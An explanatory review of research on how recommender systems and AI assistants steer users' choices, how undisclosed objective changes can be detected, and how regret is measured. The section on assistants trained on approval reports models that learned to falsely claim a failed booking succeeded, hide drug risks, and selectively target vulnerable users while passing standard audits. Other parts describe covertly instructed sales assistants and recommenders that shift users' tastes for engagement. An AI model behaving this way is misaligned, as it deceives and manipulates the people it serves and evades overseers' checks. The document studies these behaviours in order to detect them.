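# Detecting Excessive Steering and Undisclosed Objective Changes in Recommender Systems and AI Assistants, and Whether Users Regret the Nudges

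## What counts as steering, an objective change and regret

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large collection and ranks them for a particular user. Online shops, video sites and social media feeds all use them. An AI assistant can do the same job in conversation by asking what the user wants, describing some options and suggesting one. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to produce text of its own. Both kinds of system change what people choose, and would be of little use otherwise. But the company that runs the system usually has a stake in what people choose. It may earn more from one product than from another, or earn more the longer people keep watching. Researchers therefore try to find out how far these systems move people toward options they would otherwise have passed over, whether outsiders can detect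 when an operator changes a system's objective without disclosing it, and whether people later regret their choices.

Steering is a system's causal effect on which option a user chooses, in a particular direction, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is what the user would have chosen or preferred without the influence under test. This definition deliberately leaves out incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort existing notions of manipulation along these four axes in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, and have difficulty measuring each of them. Leaving them out lets a researcher measure steering first and debate the four afterwards.

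Much steering works through nudges, which influence people's choices by changing how a system presents or describes options, without removing any. Nudges predate AI. For example, making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, and people still disagree about whether that helps them or bypasses their judgement. Steering is excessive when it serves the system's goal more than neutral help would, or when the user would reject it if fully informed.

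### What a system aims at

An objective is whatever an operator has trained, instructed or configured a system to achieve. In a simple recommender, it is often a score that the software computes for every item and uses to rank them. The score might estimate how well an item matches the shopper's tastes or how much money the item will bring in. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* that online retailers may rank products by the money they expect to make.

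Other recommenders learn to increase a training reward, a number the system receives after each action. The reward is usually some form of engagement, such as a click. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that training on engagement over a long period leads the system to move users toward tastes that are easier to satisfy, because doing so raises the reward. The result is an induced preference shift, a change that the recommendations cause in what a user wants, and it can happen without any engineer asking for it.

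Assistants add a third form, a written instruction that the operator places before the conversation and that users normally never see. The operator can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. Werner and colleagues used such an instruction to make OpenAI's GPT-4 covertly sell products, and Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, did much the same with five newer models in a book-shopping experiment.

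A single shopping assistant may have several objectives. For example, its training may have rewarded users' approval, its instructions may favour a house brand, and its catalogue may be sorted by revenue before the assistant receives it. A change in any of these layers can alter what the shopper sees.

### The third pair of headphones

Suppose a shopper is deciding between two pairs of headphones, asks a shop assistant for advice, and buys a third pair that the assistant suggested. The sales record would be the same whether the third pair was new to her and suits her better than the other two, or the shop makes a bigger margin on it and the assistant discussed only the one feature where it does well.

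Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives a simpler numerical version with two headphones and two simulated shoppers. Model A costs 103 and scores 4 out of 10 for comfort, while model B costs 114 and scores 10. Both score 6 for battery life. A scores 9 and B scores 4 on another quality, which the assistant never asks about. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, and both shoppers truthfully answer comfort. A fixed selection rule that uses only the catalogue and the shopper's answer then picks B for each of them.

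Li calculates what each shopper gets out of a product *a* as

U(a) = Σ θⱼ · vₐⱼ / 10 − (pₐ − p_min) / 400

where v is the product's score on each quality, θ is the weight the shopper privately gives that quality, and the last term is a small penalty for costing more than the cheapest option.

| | First shopper | Second shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the quality left out of the question | 0.68 | 0.22 |
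| Weight on comfort | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Weight on battery life | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Benefit from A | 0.760 | 0.530 |
| Benefit from B, the recommended model | 0.525 | 0.801 |

The second shopper made a good purchase. The first gave the same honest answer to the same question but would have done much better with A. Li invented the weights, so the example doesn't show how often this happens in real shops. But one example is enough to show that even an auditor with the entire transcript, not just the receipt, could not tell these two shoppers apart.

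### Displacement, direction and later evaluation

To separate welcome discovery from excessive steering, a researcher needs three measurements that the receipt doesn't contain.

Displacement means that the choice lay outside the initial consideration set, the options the user had in mind before seeing any recommendation. This concept is standard in marketing research. Hauser's *Consideration-set heuristics* describes consumers who first narrow the market to a few products and then choose among those. Our shopper's third pair counts as displaced, but that proves little, because recommendations ordinarily widen the set. *How Do Recommender Systems Lead to Consumer Purchases?* reports a randomised field experiment at an online bookshop in which personalised recommendations raised customers' propensity to buy by 12.4%, largely because customers considered more books and engaged more with each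 one.

Displacement also misses some steering. If the assistant had persuaded the shopper to switch from one of her own two pairs to the other, displacement would be zero. Werner and colleagues gave participants only two products to choose between, and estimated that about 36% would have switched if the assistant had pushed the other one.

Direction concerns whose interest the choice favours. A single purchase can't reveal it, since a shop will sometimes profit from giving good advice. It shows up over many shoppers, as a gap between how often they pick the option the system has reason to promote and how often they would pick it under the baseline. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, write this gap as

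ATE(π; u, c) = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the promoted product, u the user's preferences, c the situation and π the commercial intervention. The term do(π) means that someone has put the intervention in place, and do(∅) means that nobody has. ATE stands for average treatment effect.

The second probability is rarely zero. In a test of 40 simulated cases, Li found that shoppers who were asked neutral questions chose the sponsored item (the one the system had an interest in promoting) 40% of the time. When the questioner was instructed to ask about the sponsored item's strong point and leave out its rival's, the figure rose to 70%. The effect of steering is the 30-point difference, so reporting only the 70% would more than double it. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, one book in five was sponsored, so picking at random would yield a sponsored book 20% of the time. A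 sponsored item is also not always a bad choice, since it was the best product for the simulated shopper in 16 of Li's 40 cases.

How much steering a study finds depends on its baseline. The 36% from Werner and colleagues compares a push toward one product with a push toward the other, so it measures the full difference between two opposing pushes rather than a departure from neutral help. The user's own earlier state is easy to record, but Carroll and colleagues objected in 2023 to using it as a baseline because people change without being manipulated and many of the changes are good, as when a news reader becomes better informed. Some formal work therefore estimates how preferences would have drifted without a recommender.

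Later evaluation is whether the user, once informed, stands by the choice. Being informed includes knowing what the system withheld, which here is the shop's stake in the third pair and what the assistant left out about the other two. Salvi and colleagues approximated this by offering participants their chosen book or a dollar, then revealing which books were sponsored and repeating the offer. A satisfaction score collected at checkout is much weaker evidence, because Li's first shopper could give five stars to headphones she would not have chosen if anyone had mentioned A's strong point.

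These measurements help distinguish the possible explanations in the headphone shop example. If shoppers choose a third pair no more often when the shop profits from it, and stand by their choice after reading a full comparison, they have discovered a pair they prefer. If the third pair is the high-margin one far more often than it would be with neutral help, the steering is excessive even if the buyers are content. If the shop gains nothing but informed buyers want their money back, the steering is still excessive under the second half of the definition, though bad advice is a more likely cause than greed.

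### Changed outputs, changed objectives and silence about either

Now suppose the assistant rarely recommended the third pair in spring and recommends it constantly in autumn. Its outputs have changed, but its objective may not have. An undisclosed objective shift has occurred only if the objective changed and the operator did not tell users.

Outputs can also change for reasons other than a new objective. The operator may have installed a newer model under the same instruction. Werner and colleagues note that a model whose training data overrepresent certain products may push users toward them without anyone intending it. The influence may also come from outside the company. Qiu and Mei list paid advertising, a platform's preference for its own products, and manipulation by third parties who exploit prompts, retrieved documents or product descriptions without the platform's cooperation.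 These look similar to an observer but call for different remedies, respectively disclosure, antitrust enforcement and better security. If a headphone maker has rewritten its product page to get the assistant to recommend its products, the shop's objective hasn't changed.

An objective can also produce new behaviour without changing. Carroll and colleagues (2023) define an incentive for a behaviour as existing when that behaviour would raise the reward during training. The system may not show the behaviour for years, because of limited data, too little training or a learning process that got stuck on a worse strategy. One of their examples is a recommender that draws users into a long video series, which they keep watching because of the time they have already spent on it. Engineers who rewarded watch time from the first day might see that pattern only after further training.

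An instruction can also change without affecting final choices. Li also tested a mild commercial instruction, which said that the platform benefited from one product but told the questioner to remain helpful. The final choice did not change in any of the 40 cases, so a tester who watched only the purchases would have missed the altered instruction.

Some changes are borderline. An operator that switches from rewarding the next click to rewarding total clicks over months has changed the objective, because the two can treat a user's tastes very differently. But the company could truthfully describe both systems as optimising for clicks.

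Disclosure depends on what a company told people and when. Qiu and Mei collected official statements as they stood in May 2026. OpenAI stated that ads in ChatGPT are labelled, are separate from the response and do not influence answers. Anthropic stated that conversations with its assistant Claude would stay free of ads and unsolicited product placements. Such promises don't show how the systems behave, but outsiders can compare later behaviour with them. A company can fail to disclose an objective that has never changed. Another might clearly announce a new commercial objective and then steer people harder than before, which would be excessive steering without an undisclosed change.

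### Regret and reversal

Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007), in *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, define regret as the emotion, partly self-blame, that people experience when they realise or imagine that their present situation would have been better had they decided differently. Studies of recommenders and assistants can detect regret in two ways. Felt regret is a user's report of wishing they had chosen differently. Reversal occurs when a user changes the choice after getting the chance to revisit it, for example on learning of the steering.

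Regret and returns don't always occur together. The shopper may wish she had bought another pair but keep the third pair because returning it is a nuisance. She may also return it in anger without blaming herself. Zeelenberg and Pieters hold that people feel regret only where they see themselves as a cause of the outcome, and that blaming the salesperson is "a simple way out of regret" which increases anger. Researchers who tell participants that a system steered them could therefore lower the regret participants report while making them want to undo the purchase.

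Measuring reversal also requires a comparison group, since people reverse choices that nobody steered. Zeelenberg and Pieters describe a 1964 experiment in which Festinger and Walster had participants rank haircuts by attractiveness and later pick one for free. Participants who knew from the start that they would get a free haircut, and so were already making a decision when they ranked, switched away from their top choice more often.

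People can also regret different parts of a decision. *Regret in Decision Making* (2002) separates regret about an outcome that compares badly with the alternative from self-blame for having chosen poorly, or process regret. Someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely may regret the decision the next morning although nothing went wrong. With the headphones, outcome regret would be about the sound, and process regret about having let a chatbot hurry her. Zeelenberg and Pieters add that acting against one's own earlier intention increases regret however things turn out. So a shopper who came for one of two pairs and left with a third may feel some regret even if the third is excellent and the advice was honest. Surveys don't always try to separate the two kinds. In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025) deliberately left "regret" undefined for participants,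 so a "yes" in their data may mean either kind or both.

All this makes regret a poor test of whether steering was wrongful. People also feel regret when nobody has done anything wrong. Good advice sometimes ends badly, and research that Zeelenberg and Pieters cite found that the act of choosing alone makes the rejected option look more attractive and produces some immediate regret.

Regret isn't necessary either. Li's first shopper can't regret passing over A if she never learns what A offered. People also feel less regret about decisions they can justify, and "the assistant recommended it" is an easy justification, so trust in a system may well reduce the regret that would reveal its steering.

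Steering is harder to judge when it changes the person who later evaluates it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewarded her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly, free of guilt and truly satisfied. Even with full information, she regrets nothing and doesn't want to reverse anything, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the original request.

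Giving the earlier self the final say also fails, as Carroll and colleagues show in the same paper. Their example is Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that followed those first preferences would encourage the patterns, including ones he would otherwise have come to question.

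## Models and simulations of how recommendations change preferences

Since neither Alice's later self nor Charlie's earlier self is a reliable judge, a researcher might ask how a person's tastes would have developed without the system. Nobody can observe this for someone who used the system, so researchers build models to estimate it. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a method that engineers could run on a platform's existing records before launching a new recommender.

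### Predicting where tastes will go

The records contain what the platform showed each user and what the user picked. Carroll and colleagues describe a user's tastes as a list of numbers, u, and each item as another list, x. The item's value to the user, written x · u, is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. If a user's tastes are 0.9 for sport and 0.1 for politics, an article purely about sport is worth 0.9 to her.

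Records show people's choices but not their tastes, so the method needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how tastes produce choices. The method uses a standard model from economics, in which people pick an item more often the more they value it and the more of the page it fills.

The engineers then train a neural network on the records. The network uses a user's history to estimate her tastes at the next step. The choice model converts this estimate into a prediction of her next pick, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match what people picked. The network learns how tastes respond to what people see, even though the data don't include anyone's tastes.

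To test a new recommender, the engineers have it fill a page for a simulated user, then draw her pick from the predicted probabilities. They add the page and the pick to her history, update the estimate of her tastes, and repeat. Doing this for many users gives a forecast of how the new recommender would change the population's tastes. The forecast depends on having old records from a good variety of recommenders, because the new one will create histories that were not in the network's training data.

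### Distance from a safe shift

The engineers still have to decide whether the forecast is worrying. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define bad changes. They name a few kinds of change that they trust, which they call safe shifts, and flag any recommender that takes people far from them. The distance is

D = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ(induced) − xₜ · uₜ(safe) ]

where xₜ is the item the user picks at step t under the new recommender and E is the average over the picks she might make. Each term compares the value of the item to the user as she has become with its value to the same user had her tastes followed the safe path.

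They use two safe paths: one in which the user keeps her initial preferences, and one in which her preferences change as they would if a recommender showed her items at random (natural preference shifts).

Suppose there are two topics, sport and politics, and the user picks a pure sport article, (1, 0).

| | Tastes (sport, politics) | Value of the article | Gap from induced value |
|---|---|---|---|
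| Induced by the recommender | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | |
| Initial | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Natural | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The recommender looks worse against the natural baseline because this user was drifting toward politics. If she had been becoming more interested in sport anyway and would have reached (0.8, 0.2), the natural gap would be 0.1, while the initial gap would still be 0.4. An engineer who investigates any gap above 0.3 would flag the recommender under the initial baseline but clear it under the natural one.

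The formula also misses some changes in preferences. If the recommender shows only sport, the sum leaves out any change in what the user thinks of politics. Since a gap can be negative, a large shift at one step can also cancel an opposite shift at another.

### Random recommendations as a stand-in for natural change

Carroll and colleagues themselves call the initial baseline very crude. *MEMOIR* (2026) reports that drift is the dominant pattern among users in Amazon review data, and a fixed baseline would count all of it against the recommender. (Amazon recommends products too, so that drift isn't purely natural either.)

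Ideally, "natural" preferences would be those a person would develop if she could see and take in everything available and had full control over how she changed. Nobody can do this, so there is no data on such preferences. Carroll and colleagues settled for random pages because these at least prevent the recommender from steering preferences in a particular direction.

But software still chooses the few items on a random page, and people respond to them. The simulated users in the 2022 paper adjust their tastes partly to suit what they expect to see, so their "natural" path is an adaptation to a random feed. Random selection also reflects whatever is common in the catalogue. On a video site where most uploads are celebrity gossip, the "natural" baseline would be a feed of mostly gossip. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, credit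 the method with some progress but think researchers still need a much better understanding of how preferences shift independently of recommendations.

Carroll and colleagues argued in 2024 that even a perfectly measured natural path may be a poor target. People use tutoring software to change in ways they wouldn't have managed alone, and a system judged by their natural path would not help them do so. Such a system can also still gain by influencing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he isn't pursuing it and would hate being one. An assistant that serves the preferences he has when left alone would push him to become a poet and keep him one.

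The 2024 paper compares eight objectives that a system could pursue when preferences change. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable action. This is a bigger problem for training a recommender on safe shifts than for using them only as an alarm, since false alarms take up the investigator's time but don't change anyone's tastes.

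### Results in a simulated population

Carroll and colleagues tested the 2022 method on simulated users because real users' true tastes can't be checked. They compared a short-horizon recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with a long-horizon one, which maximises engagement over the whole interaction. They also trained versions that were penalised for straying from the safe shifts. They scored each recommender by adding up three valuations of the items the simulated users picked.

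| Valued by | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time of the pick | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender scored 35% worse than the short-horizon one, which scored 40% worse than the penalised one. The long-horizon recommender ranks first in the top row, the only one an engagement dashboard would show, but its users ended up picking items that had almost no value by their initial tastes.

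The penalised recommender's training maximised the same three quantities that make up the total, so its win is less impressive than it looks. It is more informative that it produced about 30% less engagement than the unpenalised long-horizon version. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight expense, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree.

The size of the 35% gap also depends on how Carroll and colleagues built the simulation. They gave all users similar starting tastes and included two regions of taste in which people behave more predictably. The long-horizon recommender could therefore gain by shifting users' tastes, and they acknowledge that this would not be true in every real setting.

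These scores are based on the simulated users' true tastes, but engineers on a real platform would have only the network's estimates. When Carroll and colleagues used the learned network to both train and score the worst recommender, the unpenalised long-horizon one, its estimated score was 7.17, more than twice its true score of 3.36. The estimates still ranked the recommenders correctly. The network also worked fairly well when the choice model was deliberately wrong, and its errors in predicting users' choices, which a real platform could check, were a useful sign of how wrong that model was.

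Even an accurate estimate couldn't distinguish harmful preference changes from beneficial ones. A user who comes to love cello music through recommendations moves away from both baselines, and the method flags her along with someone the system has drawn into watching gambling videos. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish excessive steering.

### Steering that nobody intended

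The long-horizon recommender changes people's tastes even though no engineer designed it to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, explain how this happens with a system that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can improve its score by learning more about its users or by changing them so that they become easier to predict. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". The algorithm may alter people's interests, or it may drive away the people who are hard to predict. When people leave, the average taste on the platform can change even if no individual's taste does, so a researcher who tracks only averages could mistake departures for persuasion.

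Many training methods keep a system from acting on such an incentive by never letting it connect its actions with their later effects. Krueger and colleagues tested how easily that protection fails. In one test, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. They set the program to maximize only its score in the present round, so it should never cooperate, and simple learners almost never did. Then they added population-based training, a common technique that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of the programs began to cooperate, even though the reward was the same.

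They repeated the comparison in a toy news recommender, in which seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic and people visit more often if they like the top story. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate and sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. When compared at equal accuracy, it caused extra drift only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly good before it can exploit its influence on users. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, fixed the problem in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

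The experiment had the influence on users built in, so it can't show that real news sites influence their users this way, though it does illustrate how a company could steer people more than before by adopting a new training technique, without changing its objective or its metric.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender to earn clicks from simulated users by showing each one 30 political articles in a row from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. They assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on their own side's articles, an effect that some studies of social media have found. With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and later gained clicks because they had become more likely to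 click on left-wing articles. It exploited every type of simulated user except the centrist.

A rough calculation shows why this can increase clicks. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking a right-wing one, and the simulation caps any chance at 0.75. Thirty left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks on average. If seeing ten right-wing articles were enough to raise her chance of clicking a left-wing article to 0.75, those ten would bring one click on average and the next twenty, all left-wing, would bring 15, for a total of 16.

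Kasirzadeh and Evans judge whether a recommender exploits its influence by comparing it with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations couldn't change preferences. If the two ever recommend different things in the same situation, the real one counts as exploiting its influence. The test compares the systems' behaviour, so it doesn't require guessing how a person would have changed without the recommender. But outsiders can't apply it, because it requires retraining the system in that hypothetical world.

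Training a recommender over a long horizon can encourage it to change users' preferences, but shortening the horizon isn't a reliable fix. In an example from a 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, Bob dislikes conspiracy content. The recommender loses 100 points the first time it shows him some, but this makes him a believer, and each later item earns 100 points. The running total is −100, then 0, then 100, so converting Bob benefits only a system that optimizes over at least three steps. Clickbait, by contrast, earns clicks immediately and reduces trust later, so a recommender with a short horizon will use it and one with a long horizon may not. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

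A recommender can steer users without any incentive to do so. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender that tries to learn users' tastes and treats them as fixed, although users are drawn toward whatever it shows. Under some conditions it still learns their tastes correctly. But the more it repeats what has worked and the less it experiments, the more it can polarise users. An engineer would reduce this kind of steering by adding variety to the recommendations, since the system has no reward for influence that could be removed.

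All of these models derive the consequences of assuming that recommendations change people. Field experiments, such as those on the social network X, are needed to measure how strongly real feeds change people.

### Assistants trained on approval

A thumbs-up gives an AI assistant feedback much as a click does for a recommender system. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the assistant's replies. After each round, the researchers trained the assistant to give more replies like those with good ratings and fewer like those with bad ones.

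Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, because simulated users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The researchers concede that the second setting is unrealistic.

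They also varied the share of users who would reward bad advice. In a therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users were gullible or overdependent enough to do so. The assistant learned to recognise these users from background details and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Many audits would miss this kind of targeting. If an auditor tested 50 random user profiles from such a population, there would be a 36% chance that none belonged to the vulnerable 2%. The targeting would also barely change an average over all users. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language on the model trained with 2% vulnerable users and found no difference from the original model.

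Their attempts to fix the problem only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety data, even as three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. When they used another model to remove bad conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but steered users away from booking by raising doubts about the weather, which is harder to catch because it sounds like ordinary advice. When the researchers let a trained assistant reason in private before answering, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, so its reasoning wouldn't necessarily have revealed the problem.

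No real people took part, and the simulated ratings may exaggerate how often people reward bad advice. The 2% result weakens this objection, since it requires only a few such people. The researchers also saw similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They had expected longer conversations to worsen the behaviour, but training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to test this.

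Later work is closer to real use. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model repeat false information to everyone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures manipulation with human participants in three countries. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o is a real case of a company dealing with the effects of training on feedback.

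### Regret as a formula

Theorists also use the word "regret", but for a quantity they calculate. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) considers users who know what is good for them but don't always act on it. In one example, someone opens a music service at work to play calm music. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her but keep her listening longer. The service maximises listening time, so it offers her those songs. She decides rationally whether to start listening, but impulse determines how long she stays.

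She can teach the service to offer calm music by refusing the singer, which means going without music for a moment. Suppose each calm track is worth 10 to her and each distracting one 8, and she values every step γ times as much as the one before it, with γ below 1. If she always accepts the singer, she gets 8/(1 − γ) in total. If she refuses once and the service then switches to calm music for good, she gets 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali converts this into a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ), which here must exceed 5 steps. In general, when users like her are too rare to change what the service offers by default, the horizon must exceed

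r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r(b) is the value of the better item and r(a) that of the tempting one. If the distracting track were worth 9.5, she would need to plan more than 20 steps ahead. The less each wrong track costs her, the more patience it takes to be rid of them.

Formal regret over T steps is the difference between what a fully far-sighted strategy would have earned and what the user's own strategy did earn:

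Regret(T) = V(far-sighted, T) − V(actual, T)

Over 100 steps, the far-sighted listener gives up one track and collects 990 points. The impatient listener collects 800, so her regret is 190, and it grows by 2 with every further track. A button for showing disinterest can shorten the horizon a listener needs. If pressing it takes 1 point from her total and the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does, that horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5.

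Formal regret can be large even when nobody feels regret. The impatient listener may never realize that refusing a song would have changed what came next, and would then report no regret. Li's first shopper, who was 0.235 worse off with model B, is in the same position. Conversely, someone who followed the best possible strategy and had bad luck has no formal regret but may still wish she had chosen differently.

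The formula also requires fixed rewards that the researcher knows. Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that their interests don't change during a session, so his model contains no induced preference shift. If a system can change what people want, someone has to decide whether to calculate rewards from their preferences before or after the change. Alice's regret is large if measured by the tastes she had when she asked for help with her diet, but it may be zero if measured by her tastes after the assistant changed them.

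## Randomised experiments with recommender systems

A good recommender shows people things they would probably have chosen anyway, so observing a platform's users doesn't reveal how much its recommendations influence them. Suppose people watch 3 in 100 of the films that a site recommends to them and 1 in 100 of the films it doesn't. The recommendations may be persuasive, or the site may just be good at predicting taste.

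Random assignment separates these explanations. If a coin toss decides which films the site recommends, the two groups of films are equally appealing on average before anyone sees them. A later gap in viewing comes either from the recommendations or from chance, and chance matters less as the number of tosses grows. The films that weren't recommended provide the baseline, which ordinary usage records don't contain.

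The estimate is an average, so a researcher can't use it to identify which viewers would have skipped a film. It can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants earned more when they picked products that suited them. Ratings raised earnings when everyone had the same tastes. When tastes differed, ratings averaged over all consumers left average earnings unchanged but shifted money toward the type of consumer that the early ratings happened to favour.

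### Displayed ratings as anchors

Many sites show a predicted rating beside each item, such as "we think you'd give this 4.5 stars". *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on whether such predictions affect how much people say they like something. In two of the experiments, people watched television programmes and rated them immediately afterwards. The researchers altered the displayed ratings at random, and participants' own ratings moved toward the numbers they had seen. Psychologists call this pull of an earlier number on a later judgement anchoring.

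The experiments measured how people rated a programme, not which one they picked, so this effect isn't steering as defined earlier. But it makes user ratings a less reliable check for steering. Suppose a shop displays inflated predicted ratings for its high-margin headphones. Buyers would then tend to review those headphones more favourably, and an auditor who relied on the reviews would conclude that the shop had recommended well. The recommender would learn from the same reviews and promote the headphones more.

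Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, looked at whether displaying ratings differently could reduce the bias. They note that recommendations influence people's economic behaviour as well as their ratings.

### Noticing a film and being told to watch it

*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a six-month experiment on actual viewing among users of MovieLens, a website where people rate films and get suggestions for what to watch next. MovieLens is non-commercial and doesn't stream films, so the experiment measures how much a recommender influences people when its operator has no reason to favour one film over another.

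The researchers randomised films within each user's list, so every user served as their own comparison group. For each user, they ranked the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them, in order, into groups of three. They randomly assigned one film from each group to a control set, one to an exposure-only set and one to a recommendation set. On average, the three sets suited the user's tastes equally well.

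Each day they visited, users saw a survey about ten films from the exposure-only and recommendation sets, with only a title and a poster for each. Users who hadn't seen a film said what rating they expected to give it and how sure they were. The home page then displayed eight "top picks", all from the recommendation set, with the site's predicted ratings. The survey question made users think about a film without telling them that the site predicted they would like it. Comparing the two sets therefore shows the effect of a recommendation beyond bringing a film to mind.

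The researchers invited 4,572 users, of whom 1,452 enrolled. They analysed the 1,006 who completed at least one survey and stayed for at least a week. Only people who had rated between 100 and 3,000 films were eligible, so the participants were keen film-watchers.

Because MovieLens can't observe what people watch, the researchers relied on what users told them. A loose measure counted any film that a user rated during the study. A stricter one counted it only if the user had earlier marked it as unseen or gave a viewing date that fitted. For trios in which the site had asked about or recommended at least one film, the shares watched were:

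| | Strict measure | Loose measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control set | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Exposure-only set | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Recommendation set | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Recommendation had a clear effect beyond exposure on both measures. By the strict measure, it more than doubled viewing, although users still watched only about 3% of the films in the recommendation set.

Exposure accounts for 0.2 percentage points of the total effect of 2.0 under the strict measure, but 1.1 of 2.4 under the loose one. The strict measure is probably more accurate. The survey invited people to rate any film they had already seen, so the loose measure could count a film someone watched years ago as new viewing.

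Much of the effect in the online bookshop experiment mentioned earlier was attributed to customers considering more books. On MovieLens, however, bringing a film to mind seems to have mattered less than recommending it. A newer version of the MovieLens analysis, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), reaches the same conclusion and adds that the information in a recommendation matters most to less experienced consumers.

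### Whether recommendations work by changing beliefs

Aridor and colleagues argue that recommendations increase viewing by giving people information about how good a film will be. Consistent with this, users were about 1 percentage point more likely to watch a film for each extra star they expected to give it. They were about 3 points less likely to watch a film if they were completely unsure about it than if they were completely sure.

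But the recommendations barely changed these beliefs. The researchers asked users about the same films in two consecutive surveys, and between the surveys the site recommended only some of those films. On average, a recommendation neither made users more certain nor brought their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. Beliefs changed only among users who had been very unsure. For the least certain, the estimates imply that uncertainty fell by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the expected rating moved about 0.05 of a star toward the prediction.

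Multiplying these shifts in belief by the link between beliefs and viewing gives about 0.1 percentage points of extra viewing, even for the least certain users. The recommendations added 1.8 points by the strict measure, so beliefs, as measured here, explain only a small part of the effect.

The measured shifts probably understate the true ones, though, because a user whom a recommendation fully convinced would have watched the film and had no expectation left to report. Recommendations also led users to look for more information. They raised the chance that a user opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from about 1.2%, while the survey question alone had no such effect. The expectations of users who opened the page moved about 0.2 stars closer to the site's prediction, but these users chose to open it, so they may have been more open to persuasion from the start. The experiment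 gives much better evidence that recommendations increase viewing than about why they do.

Watching a film may also influence later choices. Users were more certain about unseen films that resembled ones they had already watched, and greater certainty was associated with more viewing. A recommendation that leads someone to watch a film could therefore steer them towards similar films even after it is no longer shown. These links are only correlations, however, and simply having had a similar film recommended had no detectable effect.

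### A record of what people expected beforehand

Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024), in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*, kept collecting expectations from March 2023 to May 2024 and released them publicly. They replaced the separate survey, which users found taxing, with a row on the home page that asked about eight films at a time. In July 2023, after seeing how often people answered, they cut the pool from roughly 10,000 films to about 1,100. A smaller pool covers less of the catalogue but yields more answers for each film.

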